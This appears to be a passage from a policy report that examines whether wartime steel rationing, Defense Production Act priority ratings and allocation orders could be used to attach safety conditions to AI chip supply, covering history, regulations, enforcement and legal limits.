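Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had run the Army-Navy Munitions Board, designed the new system with officials, automotive engineers and British advisers in meetings held behind locked doors. The War Production Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan on November 2, 1942. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. Nearly every weapon and machine needed at least one of these metals, so Eberstadt expected that limiting them would be enough to control production across the economy.

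The claimant agencies, such as the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission (which built merchant ships), told the board how much of each metal they needed. The board compared the total with supply and gave each agency a fixed quantity. Landon-Lane and Rockoff count seven claimants at the start. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943), including the Office of Civilian Supply, which represented ordinary consumers.

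Each agency then divided its metal among its main contractors, who divided theirs among subcontractors. Suppose the Navy gives a shipyard 50,000 tons of steel. The yard keeps 40,000 tons for hulls and passes 10,000 to a turbine maker, which keeps 7,000 and passes 3,000 to a foundry. Each quantity comes with an allotment number, which works like a ration ticket. The foundry puts the number on its order, and the steel mill fills the order and reports the shipment to the board.

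The shipyard in this example has to give up 10,000 tons of its own allotment to supply the turbine maker. Under the old system, it could have copied its rating onto the turbine order without giving up any metal. The change tied total allotments to the amount of metal available and made contractors do much of the rationing themselves. It didn't suit products such as ordinary bolts and motors, which manufacturers sold to many customers, so their makers got allotments directly from the board.

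In the fourth quarter of 1943, the agencies still requested 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, over a quarter more than the expected supply, as Landon-Lane and Rockoff report. The board gave them 16.9 million tons, which was still about 10 percent more than it thought the mills would produce, apparently because it wanted to keep the mills under pressure.

The plan took partial effect on April 1, 1943, and full effect on July 1, eight months after it was announced. Staffing seems to have caused much of the delay. Eberstadt's files on the plan deal almost entirely with hiring, because few people who understood materials control would move to Washington full time. The board also set up schools to teach the new procedures to its own staff, military officers and businessmen. Nelson fired Eberstadt in February 1943, before the plan took effect.

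Manufacturers could still run short of finished parts when metal was rationed. A shipyard might have all the steel it needed for the quarter but too few valves. Parts makers still worked from priority ratings, and when they had too many top-rated orders, they filled them by date. The Navy might therefore receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while the Army waited for something it needed at once. The board was already scheduling the production and distribution of some scarce parts, such as compressors and jewel bearings, and in February 1943 it extended this control to more of them. Buyers needed its approval to order the most critical parts. In June it began tracing parts through each layer of subcontractors to the ship or tank they were meant for. It made the tracing compulsory in September, then simplified it the following February because the paperwork had become unworkable.

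Even the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, relied on several allocation methods. The Manhattan District History's *Priorities Program* lists priority ratings, separate urgency rankings for machine tools, production schedules, metal allotments and directives that overrode other orders.

### Whether the plan raised production

Many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with rescuing the war effort. In his influential 1951 history, Eliot Janeway wrote that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". Annual figures seem to support him, since American munitions output at constant prices rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943.

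Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at monthly figures instead and found that most of the increase came too early for the plan to have caused it. By July 1943, when the plan became compulsory, munitions production had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. In statistical tests, they found that its growth sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, with no significant change when the plan took effect. Growth in ammunition production also sped up in February 1943, still before the plan began. They think the early delays mostly reflected the time it takes to build factories, and that markets did a good deal of the coordination.

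By then metal was also easier to get. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum production in October, and both then fell because orders did. The agencies passed on only 93 percent of their carbon steel allotment to contractors in the third quarter. Some may have been keeping a reserve, which would be consistent with a shortage, but others had asked for too much or found they needed less. Landon-Lane and Rockoff conclude that the tickets were not worth much, which suggests that little excess demand remained.

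This is strong evidence against Janeway's claim that the plan caused the surge in production, but weaker evidence that the plan was useless. An index of total output doesn't measure whether landing craft arrived in time for the troops who needed them, and matching supply to need was one of the plan's main purposes. Contractors also had five months' notice before the plan began, so some may have cut their orders in advance. But the results give no reason to expect that an allocation system would quickly fix a shortage of accelerators. If such a system took most of a year to set up, new factories might have eased the shortage by then.

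The government brought the plan back during the Korean War. In July 1951 the Commerce Department's National Production Authority began to ration steel, copper and aluminum under the new DPA. It ended general rationing in 1953 as supplies improved. The DPA gave the president separate powers over priorities and allocation, which correspond to the two methods officials had tried in the 1940s.

### How officials enforced the rules

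A manufacturer with more metal than it needed could hoard it, resell it or make civilian goods with it. The War Production Board therefore limited inventories as well as purchases. Because mills reported their shipments and plants reported their stocks, auditors could compare what a company had bought with what it had made. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, cheating was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

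The board could also issue a suspension order, which temporarily cut off a violator's access to scarce materials. This was quicker than a prosecution and withheld the same resource the company had misused. The Federal Register (1943) for February 20 lists two such orders, against the De Witt-Nash Company and the Thomas Oil Company. The Supreme Court upheld a similar order in 1944, in a case about fuel oil. An AI allocator could similarly stop deliveries to a developer that had broken its safety condition.

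Large suppliers broke the rules too. Time's *Contribution to Defeat* reports that the board accused two of the country's biggest steelmakers, Carnegie-Illinois and Jones & Laughlin, of "repeated, deliberate violations" since June 1941. It said they had shipped civilian steel to favored customers while war orders waited. On February 21, officials told Jones & Laughlin to stop shipping steel pipe after March 14, except on orders with a sufficiently high rating. The company had made no such pipe since October, but it immediately put large quantities of good steel into pipe production. The three weeks' notice gave it time to serve its customers before the rule applied. If a government announced a safety condition on future chip deliveries, Nvidia and its customers would have a similar incentive to complete as many sales as possible before the start date.

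### Executive Order 9370

The rules described so far all concerned what companies did with scarce materials. In August 1943 the government tried using the allocation of materials to influence how employers treated their workers.

The National War Labor Board settled disputes between employers and unions during the war. Both sides had agreed to avoid strikes and lockouts and to accept the board's decisions, and both had representatives on it. But the board could not directly force an employer or union to comply. The government could seize the employer's plant, but that was a drastic step.

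*Executive Order 9370* (Roosevelt, 1943), issued on August 16, offered a milder penalty. If the board reported that an employer had disobeyed it, the director of economic stabilization could tell other agencies to withhold or withdraw the employer's government contracts and "any priorities, benefits or privileges" the executive branch had given it. The penalty would last until the board reported that the employer had complied. Unions could also lose benefits, such as automatic dues collection at plants the government had seized, and individual workers could lose their draft deferments.

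According to the text, officials could cut off an employer's priorities over conduct unrelated to how it used its materials. An employer that used all its steel as promised could still lose its priority for refusing a wage increase. But such conduct was connected to the war effort because labor disputes could stop production.

Officials seldom used the power. Chalmers and Derber (1950), in *Problems and Policies of Dispute Settlement and Wage Stabilization*, report that the War Labor Board decided 17,650 disputes and referred only about 100 of them to other parts of the government. Many of those went to the stabilization director under the order, but he or other officials tried its sanctions in only a "few cases". There seems to be no exact count. The sanctions were not very effective. Sometimes officials doubted that they were legal, sometimes the threat failed to persuade anyone, and sometimes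 the government held back because it needed the employer's production.

That last problem was inherent in the order. The Associated Press, in the Greymouth Evening Star's *U.S.A. Affairs* (1943), explained the new penalties as an option for cases where seizing a plant would impede the war effort. But withholding steel from the plant would also impede the war effort, possibly more than seizing it, since the government could keep a seized plant running. An AI allocator would face the same difficulty with a developer whose models the military relied on, because a threat to withhold chips would be less believable the more the government needed the developer.

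The board sent its 46 hardest disputes to the president, who settled six by appealing to the parties and seized the property in the other 40. Employers had caused 19 of the seizures and unions 21. Production continued or resumed at nearly all the seized properties, but in 12 of the 19 employer cases the government had to keep the property until the end of the war because the owner never accepted the board's decision.

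One of the seized companies was Montgomery Ward, a large retailer whose chairman, Sewell Avery, had defied the board over a union contract. The government took over its properties in April 1944, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. The company looked vulnerable to the milder penalty of losing its supplies, since it had filed 35,466 applications for priority supplies, according to a court opinion on vLex. But it also sold $35 million of farm machinery and equipment a year, so cutting it off would have hurt farmers who had no part in the dispute.

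The board was extremely reluctant to use another of its powers because the penalty was so severe. If an employer paid wages above the legal limit, the rules required the government to disallow the entire wage as a tax deduction, not just the excess. For example, if 100 employees each earned $1 an hour, including five cents too much, for 16 weeks of 40 hours, the employer would have overpaid them by $3,200 but would lose the deduction on $64,000. In July 1943 the board won the right to recommend smaller penalties, and in December 1944 the right to set them itself. A complete cutoff of compute could be just as hard to use against a developer that had, for instance, filed a test report two weeks late, so delaying part of a shipment would be a more credible threat.

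Most employers and unions obeyed without being penalized. The board resolved over 95 percent of its disputes with no further threat to production, which Chalmers and Derber credit partly to patriotism and partly to both sides having helped make its decisions. They also doubt that the voluntary system would have lasted without the government's power to seize the plants of the few who refused. If the same holds for AI, developers might be more willing to follow safety conditions they had helped write, but the government would still need a strong penalty for holdouts, and withdrawing priorities wasn't strong enough in 1943.

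### How well the analogy holds

Metal was much easier to ration than accelerators would be. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) defined the materials it covered as carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminum in listed forms and shapes. A ton of a given steel plate was about as useful in 1944 as in 1943. But if a government allotted a developer 10,000 accelerators a quarter and the next model were three times as fast, the developer's allotment would effectively triple without anyone deciding that it should. Officials could count operations per second instead, but that would miss differences in memory and networking.

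In this respect accelerators are more like the valves and motors that the War Production Board struggled to schedule. But the board had to handle many different parts from many companies, whereas about four companies design nearly all the accelerators used for frontier training outside China. Tracing accelerator sales would take far less paperwork, at least as far as the first buyer.

Wartime officials could also mostly stop checking where metal went once manufacturers had built it into a ship or tank. An AI accelerator works for years, and its owner can put it to a new use or rent it out at any time, so officials would have to keep checking for as long as the chip was useful.

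The wartime system also depended on the government as a customer. War production grew from 2 percent of American output in 1939 to 10 percent in 1941 and 40 percent in 1943, according to ibiblio's *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. Allotments could follow military contracts from the Navy to a shipyard to a foundry because the Navy had placed the first order. Private companies place most orders for accelerators, so there are few government contracts for allotments to follow. Officials would have to deal directly with developers and cloud companies, as wartime officials did with manufacturers under the Production Requirements Plan. That might be manageable with a handful of frontier developers instead of thousands of plants, but officials would have no war plan to use in deciding whether OpenAI or Anthropic should get the next 10,000 chips.

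They would also have less time. The Controlled Materials Plan took eight months to go from announcement to full operation, even though the country was at war and already had an experienced rationing agency. At OpenAI's recent growth rate of about fourfold a year, a developer would have two and a half times as much computing power after eight months. A peacetime government would probably need longer, because companies without a patriotic reason to cooperate would be more likely to sue.

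The purpose would also differ, since wartime officials rationed metal mainly to get more weapons built, while a safety condition might slow a developer down. The closer wartime parallel is the War Production Board's roughly 750 orders restricting what manufacturers could make or which materials they could use. One such order banned chrome from car trim and baby carriages. It is much harder to check whether a developer has tested its model properly than whether a baby carriage has chrome on it.

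## How defense-priority ratings work

The United States still runs a priority system, now with two ratings instead of the many it used in the 1940s. A supplier must fill orders rated DO before unrated orders, and orders rated DX before both. The Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), a set of Commerce Department regulations under the Defense Production Act (DPA), governs ratings for industrial goods, including computer chips. A government that wanted to serve careful AI developers first would therefore already have a working system, but getting a commercial developer into it would be harder because the system exists for defense programs.

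### From approval to delivery

Every rated order must support an approved program. The federal regulation *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (eCFR, 2025) requires one of three cabinet secretaries to first determine in writing that the program is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Secretary of Defense decides on military and space programs, the Secretary of Energy on energy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security on everything else, such as disaster preparedness. The Commerce Department then authorizes agencies, chiefly the Defense Department, to put ratings on their own orders. A private company may use a rating only if it is filling a rated order or has special permission.

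Suppose the Air Force orders a computer with 2,000 accelerators from a server maker for an approved electronics program. The order must include a rating with the program's symbol (here DO-A7), a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that certifies the order for national defense use. "As soon as possible" doesn't count as a date. The server maker has 15 working days to accept or reject the order in writing, or 10 if the order is rated DX. After a disaster, an agency can shorten this deadline to as little as six hours.

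The server maker usually has to accept the order. If it can't deliver on the requested date, it must offer the earliest date it can meet, and it can't use a previous promise of the machines to an unrated customer as an excuse. It can schedule the Air Force's order after DO and DX orders that it accepted earlier.

A supplier may refuse a rated order in a few cases:

- The buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
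- The supplier doesn't sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.
- The buyer makes the item itself, unless the buyer is the US government.
- Filling the order would violate another Commerce order under the same laws.

Memory makers have been asking for deposits, so under the payment exception a contractor with a rated order but no cash for the deposit might lose its place. The own-use exception could let a company that designs accelerators for its own data centers refuse rated orders for them. But if it has sold some in the past two years, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of its production that it sold, whichever is greater.

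Suppliers may not charge customers more for rated orders than for comparable unrated ones, or impose different terms on them. Nvidia therefore couldn't choose on its own to demand a safety promise only from customers with rated orders. It would have to demand the same promise from everyone or leave the matter to the government.

The server maker must put the DO-A7 rating on its own order to Nvidia for the accelerators, and Nvidia must put it on its order to Micron for memory. A company may leave the rating off orders below a threshold of at least $125,000 if the goods will arrive in time without it. Passing ratings down to suppliers in this way helped cause the rating inflation of the 1940s, and the current rules forbid companies to use a rating to get more goods than they need or to get them earlier than needed.

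Ratings have no legal force outside the United States. The Pentagon has arrangements with Canada and 16 other countries under which it can seek priority for its orders from companies there. Those countries include South Korea, home of Samsung and SK hynix, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, but not Taiwan, home of TSMC. Nvidia could ask TSMC to hurry wafers for a rated order, but American law would not require TSMC's Taiwanese factories to agree. If TSMC refused, Nvidia would have to fill the order from the wafers it was already getting, leaving fewer for its other customers.

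Willfully breaking the rules is a crime. The DPA caps the fine at $10,000 and the prison term at one year, the same maximum that applied to cheating under the Controlled Materials Plan in 1943. The fine would hardly deter a chip company, but the prison term might deter its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and Commerce can audit companies, subpoena their records and inspect their property. Companies must keep those records for at least three years.

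A supplier that obeys a rated order gets legal protection. If Nvidia delays OpenAI's chips to fill a rated order, OpenAI can't collect damages from Nvidia for the delay, even if a court later finds the government's order invalid.

### What a rating does to the other buyers

Suppose a supplier makes 100,000 accelerators in a quarter and has orders for 130,000, all due by the end of it.

| Orders | Units ordered | Delivered on time | Delayed |
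|---|---|---|---|
| DX | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| DO | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Unrated | 90,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |

The supplier fills the DX and DO orders in full and has 60,000 units left for customers who wanted 90,000. The difference between DX and DO doesn't matter here because there are enough accelerators for both. If the two together came to more than 100,000, some DO orders would be delayed too. When orders with the same rating conflict, the supplier first fills the one with the earlier delivery date. If the dates are the same, it first fills the one it received earlier.

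The supplier has to change its schedule only if it would otherwise miss a rated delivery date. If the DO orders in the example were due a quarter later, the supplier could ship unrated orders first.

If the same orders come in every quarter and nobody cancels, the backlog of unrated orders grows by 30,000 units each quarter. Unrated orders are filled at 60,000 units a quarter, so their wait grows by about six and a half weeks each quarter. Without ratings, all orders would share the shortage, and the wait would grow by about four weeks a quarter.

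When the government rates some orders under DPAS, unrated customers wait longer on average, but the supplier decides which of them to delay. The supplier could cut every unrated order by a third, or it could fill most of them and delay one developer's entire order of 30,000 chips. This is a serious weakness in a safety scheme, since a careless developer with a big deposit and a long contract might face little delay while a careful startup outside the program loses its chips.

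### Where a safety condition could enter

A rating has to support an approved program, so the most natural place for a safety condition is in the terms for joining one. Suppose the Department of Homeland Security approved a program to protect power grids from AI-assisted cyberattacks and paid frontier developers to build defensive models for it. The contracts could require each developer to test its models for dangerous abilities and guard their weights against theft. In return, the department could rate the contracts and support ratings for the accelerators the work needed. If a developer broke these terms, the department could end the contract. The rules would then require the developer to cancel its rated orders or remove the ratings, because it would no longer need the goods to fill a rated order.

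Commerce could also ask about safety when a developer applied to use a rating for a training cluster. A contractor can automatically use its customer's rating to buy parts that go into the finished product. But a training cluster stays with the developer, and the rules require special rating authority for production equipment and for computers "when not used as production items." So the developer would probably have to apply, however Commerce classified the cluster. Officials would examine its plans before deciding, which gives them a chance to ask questions that they don't get with an ordinary rated order.

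If Commerce wrote a safety condition into its permission, sellers would have to help enforce it. The rules forbid a company from delivering an item if it has reason to believe that the buyer will use the item in violation of an official action. Nvidia would have to stop a shipment and tell Commerce if it learned that the developer was ignoring the condition. This assumes that the DPA lets Commerce impose such a condition.

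The regulations let officials refuse special help with priorities when a request is an attempt to "gain competitive advantage." A scheme that gives careful developers chips sooner, so that they can get ahead of careless ones, offers this advantage. Officials would therefore have to justify each rating by the program's need for the chips, and treat the developer's advantage over its rivals as a side effect.

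Rated orders might also affect the clusters that developers already operate. DPAS covers services as well as goods, so an agency could place a rated order for computing time or for access to a model. This resembles LawAI's idea of making uncooperative companies put other work ahead of frontier training. A developer that never sells computing time could refuse to provide it, because suppliers don't have to perform a service they don't offer, but it would have a much weaker case for refusing to serve a model it already sells to the public. If the order were large enough, the developer might have to move accelerators from training to inference.

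The agency would have to need the service and pay for it, though. It couldn't order answers it had no use for just to keep a developer's chips busy. Rated orders for services could therefore slow a careless developer's training only while the military or another approved program had real work for that developer.

### How far this reaches commercial training

A developer can use a rating only for what its rated work requires. If a defense contract needs 2,000 accelerators and the developer's next commercial model needs 100,000, the rating speeds up delivery of about 2 percent of the accelerators. The agency could still demand that the developer follow the safety condition in all its work, but faster delivery of 2,000 accelerators would be a small reward for changing how it trains all its models.

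The developer might argue that the military will use the same model as its commercial customers, so the defense contract needs all 100,000 chips. If the agency and Commerce agreed, the rating would cover the entire training run, and the safety condition could too. This is probably the most realistic way for ratings to reach frontier training. But it depends on a loose reading of the rule against ordering more than the program needs, and developers whose own chip orders were delayed would have good reason to challenge that reading.

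A developer that stays outside the program faces only the delay, and the length of the delay depends on how much of the supply goes to rated orders. The next table keeps total orders at 130,000 and supply at 100,000, and assumes that the supplier cuts all unrated orders equally.

| Rated orders | Unrated orders | Unrated units delivered on time | Share of unrated orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130,000 | 100,000 | 77% |
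| 1,000 | 129,000 | 99,000 | 77% |
| 40,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 | 67% |
| 70,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0% |

If rated orders take 1 percent of supply, a developer outside the approved programs loses almost nothing. The government would have to rate orders for 70 percent of the supplier's accelerators to cut that developer's on-time deliveries to half of what it ordered. Ordinary military purchases are unlikely to come close to that, since commercial buyers place most of the orders. The threat becomes serious only if the approved programs include most of the other frontier developers' demand. The government would then be allocating the commercial AI industry's chips in the name of defense procurement.

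Even a small program could matter to a developer that wanted government work for reasons other than the rating. Losing a contract also means losing revenue and standing with the military, and some companies might accept a safety condition to keep those. But their incentive would then come from the contract, so the agency could attach the same condition without any rating.

### How often agencies use ratings

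Agencies placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or nearly 1,000 a day, according to *Defense Production Act* (Russell, 2025), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Nearly all the ratings supported military goods and services, such as parts for aircraft and ships. The Department of Homeland Security, a likely home for a civilian AI program, placed only about 1,500 in those seven years, and nearly half of those were for supplies to recover from natural disasters. The Departments of Agriculture and Transportation reported none.

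The total of 2.5 million ratings is a rough estimate that the Defense Department gave GAO, based on how many prime contracts it had awarded each year. It is good evidence that ratings are routine in military buying, but it doesn't measure how often suppliers actually moved rated orders ahead of other customers' orders. It therefore provides little evidence of how the system would perform in a severe shortage of accelerators.

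GAO also found that companies with rated orders from the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not always understand their duty to pass the rating to suppliers. If Nvidia received a rated order for accelerators but did not rate its own order for the memory, for instance, Micron could serve other customers first. Both departments have since tried to educate contractors and their own staff.

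### The pandemic record

During the COVID-19 pandemic, HHS had its own regulations for rating health supplies, which worked much like DPAS. In April 2020 it signed a rated contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. The government also rated orders for vaccines and the materials needed to make them, so that suppliers of items such as filters and bags would fill vaccine makers' orders first.

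GAO reported in November 2020 that agencies were struggling to track their priority-rated contracts for the pandemic response, and it asked the White House budget office to write reporting guidance. Russell told Congress that in July 2021, well over a year into the pandemic, the office created a way to collect data on past and future COVID-19 awards. An AI scheme would need a register of priority-rated contracts from its first day. Without one, officials couldn't check whether developers subject to a safety condition were getting their chips sooner, or which other buyers were waiting longer as a result.

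Rated orders also delayed unrated customers during the pandemic. In December 2020 the drug company Horizon Therapeutics announced that it was running short of Tepezza, its treatment for thyroid eye disease. Its contract manufacturer, Catalent, had to give production slots to rated vaccine orders, and supplies did not resume until the following spring. Horizon had done nothing wrong and patients needed its drug, but the government had decided that vaccines were more urgent. A developer outside an AI program could lose months of chip deliveries in the same way, whether or not it had been careless about safety.

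### An authority that keeps running out

The power to issue ratings under the DPA is temporary. Congress has renewed the law at least 53 times since 1950, according to the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense, and has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a law passed in December 2025 moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. The spending bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026) then moved it to December 11, 2026. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that the bill became law on September 2.

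The DPA's priority power is not permanent, though a few other parts of the act are. If it lapses, the government can still prioritize military orders under the Selective Service Act of 1948 and related statutes, which DPAS also implements. A civilian AI program run by Homeland Security would not have that backup. In August, the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) outlined a broader bill now before Congress.

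Short renewals weaken a safety condition even if Congress never misses a deadline. The renewal that began in September lasted ten weeks, but a developer deciding whether to spend a year improving the security of its model weights would want to know that priority would still be available when it finished.

### Priority-rated orders in the European Union

The European Union adopted a narrower version of the tool in its Chips Act of 2023. An American agency can rate an order whether or not there is a shortage. The European Commission can issue a priority-rated order only after the Council, which represents the member states, has activated a "crisis stage". The Council may do this when serious disruptions cause a shortage of chips or their materials, and the shortage keeps critical sectors such as energy, health and defense from getting or repairing essential products. The first activation can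 last up to 12 months.

During the crisis stage, the Commission can order certain chip plants to put crisis-relevant products ahead of their other orders. This duty applies to plants with a special status under the act, which brings benefits such as faster permits, and to companies that agreed they might receive such orders when they took public money. A plant can ask for relief if it cannot fill the order or if doing so would be an unreasonable burden. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 1.5 percent of its average daily turnover for each working day it does not comply. For a company with €10 billion in annual sales, the maximum is about €400,000 a day, a far stronger deterrent than the DPA's $10,000.

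The act also requires a chip company in the EU to tell the Commission if it receives a foreign priority order. If that order seriously affects Europe's critical sectors, the Commission can require the company to put European orders first. If the US tried to extend a rating to European suppliers, the Commission could therefore issue a competing order.

The European system already includes the kind of bargain a safety scheme would need, in which a company accepts a duty in return for a public benefit. But the duty is to supply chips in a crisis, and it applies to the chip manufacturer, not the AI developer that uses them. A shortage that only slowed AI training would not trigger the duty, and Europe makes few of the chips used for that training. TSMC's plant in Dresden, for example, is meant to make older types of chips for cars and industry. The Commission consulted on revising the act in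 autumn 2025. Even with a looser trigger, priority-rated orders could do little for AI safety in Europe unless the revision also covered the cloud providers and chip sellers that supply developers there.

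## Allocation orders and their legal limits

An allocation order can leave a buyer with no supply at all, whereas a rated order only moves a buyer up the queue. The DPA also lets the president attach conditions to an allocation, which makes this power the most direct route to an AI safety requirement under existing American law. But the government has hardly used it in the past 70 years, so lawyers have to guess at its limits.

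### The text of section 101

Both powers come from section 101 of the act, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Defense Production* (2022). One clause covers priorities, and the other lets the president allocate materials, facilities and services in the way and "upon such conditions" that he thinks the national defense requires. Congress added "services" in 1991, so the power now covers rented computing time as well as chips.

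Congress also set a limit. In 1953, as Korean War rationing ended, it took back most of the president's control over civilian markets. Since then he has been able to control the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that:

- the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense; and
- there is no other way to meet defense needs for it without disrupting normal civilian distribution so badly that it causes "appreciable hardship".

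The hardship finding would be difficult to make for accelerators. Suppose suppliers can make 100,000 a quarter, civilian buyers want 127,000 and the military wants 3,000. If all buyers shared the shortage equally, civilian buyers would get 77 percent of what they ordered. If the military used rated orders to get all of its 3,000, civilian buyers would get 76 percent, a difference too small to count as a hardship.

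Now suppose officials decide that the 60,000 civilian orders for frontier training are also a defense need. Rated orders would then take 63,000 accelerators, and the remaining civilian buyers would get only 55 percent of what they wanted. That shortage might well be a hardship, which would justify allocation. But officials would then have to explain why they were denying chips to a careless developer whose work they had just called essential. Their best answer is probably that the country's defense requires tested models that foreign spies can't steal, so careless training doesn't meet the need.

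The government might try to avoid making these findings. The limit applies to "any material", whereas a neighboring provision on energy mentions materials, services and facilities, so a government lawyer could argue that rented computing time is a service and needs no findings. This argument is risky because the act's definition of materials includes some services connected with their use. The lawyer could also argue that an order covering five developers doesn't control *general* distribution, but that would be hard to maintain if the five were buying most of the chips.

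### Set-asides, directives and allotments

Commerce's DPAS regulations provide for three types of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve materials or capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. A directive requires a company to take or stop certain actions, such as ending production of an item or diverting materials to another use. An allotment sets the maximum amount of a material, service or facility that may go to a specific use.

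Here is how each might carry a safety condition. The quantities are invented.

| Type | Who receives it | Order in outline | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Chip designers | Reserve 20 percent of next quarter's accelerators for rated orders from a cyber-defense program | Only developers that protect their model weights to a set standard may join the program |
| Directive | Cloud providers and developers | Divert listed clusters from training runs above 10^26 operations to other work | The directive stops applying to a developer once an outside tester has examined its latest model |
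| Allotment | Developers and their suppliers | Buy or deliver no more than 10,000 accelerators a quarter for frontier training | The limit rises to 30,000 for a developer that meets the testing and security requirements |

The set-aside is the most cautious option because the order to the chip designers wouldn't mention safety. The safety condition would be in the rules for joining the program. The set-aside would still have the weakness of every rated order, that the program has to need the chips.

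Of the three, only a directive could easily cover accelerators already in use. It resembles the order Bullock and colleagues sketched, which would require putting other work first. It is also the closest to a training license, so developers would be most likely to challenge it in court.

An allotment sets a ceiling but doesn't guarantee any chips. If a careful developer had an allotment of 30,000 accelerators, Nvidia could still sell them to somebody else. To guarantee supply, Commerce would need to combine the allotment with a set-aside or a directive requiring Nvidia to fill the allotted orders.

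The DPAS regulations let Commerce use allocation only as a last resort, when ratings can't meet defense needs or would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. Commerce must first write a plan that describes the shortage, the quantities involved and the likely effects on civilian buyers. If the plan would control general distribution, the president must approve the findings. Commerce must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers and may not make any company give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. An order that bound Nvidia but exempted the chips Google makes for itself might break that last rule.

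### The Interior Department's rule as a template

The newest allocation rule covers energy. President Trump gave the Department of the Interior section 101 powers that the Energy Department had long held alone. Interior's rule for using them adopts the Energy Department's regulations with minor edits, so it has the same three types of allocation order as DPAS. The rule is set for publication on December 4, 2026, and takes effect that day. The public then has 60 days to comment.

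Commerce already has power over chips under DPAS and wouldn't need a new rule to allocate them. But if it wanted a standing safety condition, it could follow Interior's outline:

1. **Authority and findings.** Name the defense program, and record the president's findings on scarcity and hardship.
2. **Definitions.** Say which accelerators, training runs and developers the rule covers.
3. **Allocation.** Set the quantities, the safety condition and the date on which the order ends.
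4. **Compliance.** Say what evidence a developer must file and who may inspect it.
5. **Exceptions and appeals.** Let a developer contest a finding that it has broken the condition before it loses a shipment.

Developers would probably care most about appeals. A developer that lost three months' allocation of chips because of a mistaken test report could lose its place at the frontier, and admitting the mistake later would not restore it.

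Interior could act quickly partly because it was copying rules that energy companies already knew. A safety condition would be new to developers, who could sue Commerce if it skipped the usual comment period. Interior could also rely on the national energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office, while a president would have to make a new case for an emergency involving AI.

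Section 101 has a separate provision on energy, but officials could not simply use it to cut off a careless developer's electricity, because its purpose is to maximize domestic energy supplies. It would be a better basis for getting power to a data center. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, the former military appeals judge Baker (2021) thought the government might need to do this in a crisis.

### Whether the act is in force

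In early December 2026 the DPA was in force, but section 101 was due to expire on December 11 unless Congress renewed it again. Trump had invoked the act in October, formally determining that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defense (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*).

If Congress missed the deadline, some parts of the act would survive. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four permanent sections, which cover limits on the president's powers, legal protection for companies that obey orders, voluntary agreements and reviews of foreign investment. A 1975 law also preserves the separate energy power, so Interior could keep allocating equipment to oil producers. Commerce, however, would lose its main authority to allocate accelerators to AI developers.

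The longer-term renewal bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the act to September 30, 2031, but also narrow it. Under the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service, the president could use the priority and allocation powers only to deal with a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. Davidson (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed attaching the bill to a larger House bill, apparently the annual defense authorization.

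Under the new limit, a president who wanted to allocate accelerators would first have to declare a national emergency over AI. That might be politically awkward, but it probably wouldn't be much of a legal obstacle, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

### The mask order of April 2020

Lawyers disagree about when the government last used the allocation power. Baker wrote in 2021 that the government appeared not to have used it since the Korean War, except to designate civilian aircraft for emergency military use. Bullock and colleagues also thought it had not been used since the Cold War, but in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) cited the redirection of medical supplies during the pandemic as a more recent use.

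In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the government's allocation power to restrict exports of protective equipment. President Trump had found in March that protective equipment and ventilators met the legal test for controlling civilian distribution, and he delegated the power first to the health department and then to Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department. In April FEMA issued a temporary rule that expressly allocated five kinds of protective equipment, including N95 masks and surgical gloves, to domestic use. Exporters could not ship them abroad without FEMA's approval. Customs officers held shipments while FEMA decided whether to release them, keep them in the country or buy them with a rated order.

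So the government did use the allocation power in the pandemic, and the claims that it had gone unused since the Korean War or the Cold War are wrong. Bullock and colleagues also wrote that the Biden administration never invoked the power, which may be true in the sense that it issued no new allocation order. But it inherited FEMA's order, which the Trump administration had extended to June 2021.

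Later in April, FEMA attached something like a condition. It exempted manufacturers that had supplied foreign customers continuously since the start of the year, as long as at least 80 percent of their US production of the item had gone to US buyers over the previous 12 months. Whether a company could export a shipment of masks therefore depended on its sales conduct over the previous year, which officials could check from its records.

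The FEMA order is a useful but limited precedent for AI. It kept masks in the country without dividing them among American hospitals, and its 80 percent test concerned where the masks went. FEMA did not use the masks as leverage over anything else the manufacturers did. A condition barring a developer from reselling its accelerators abroad would be close to FEMA's, but one requiring it to test its models would go much further.

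### The case for a safety condition

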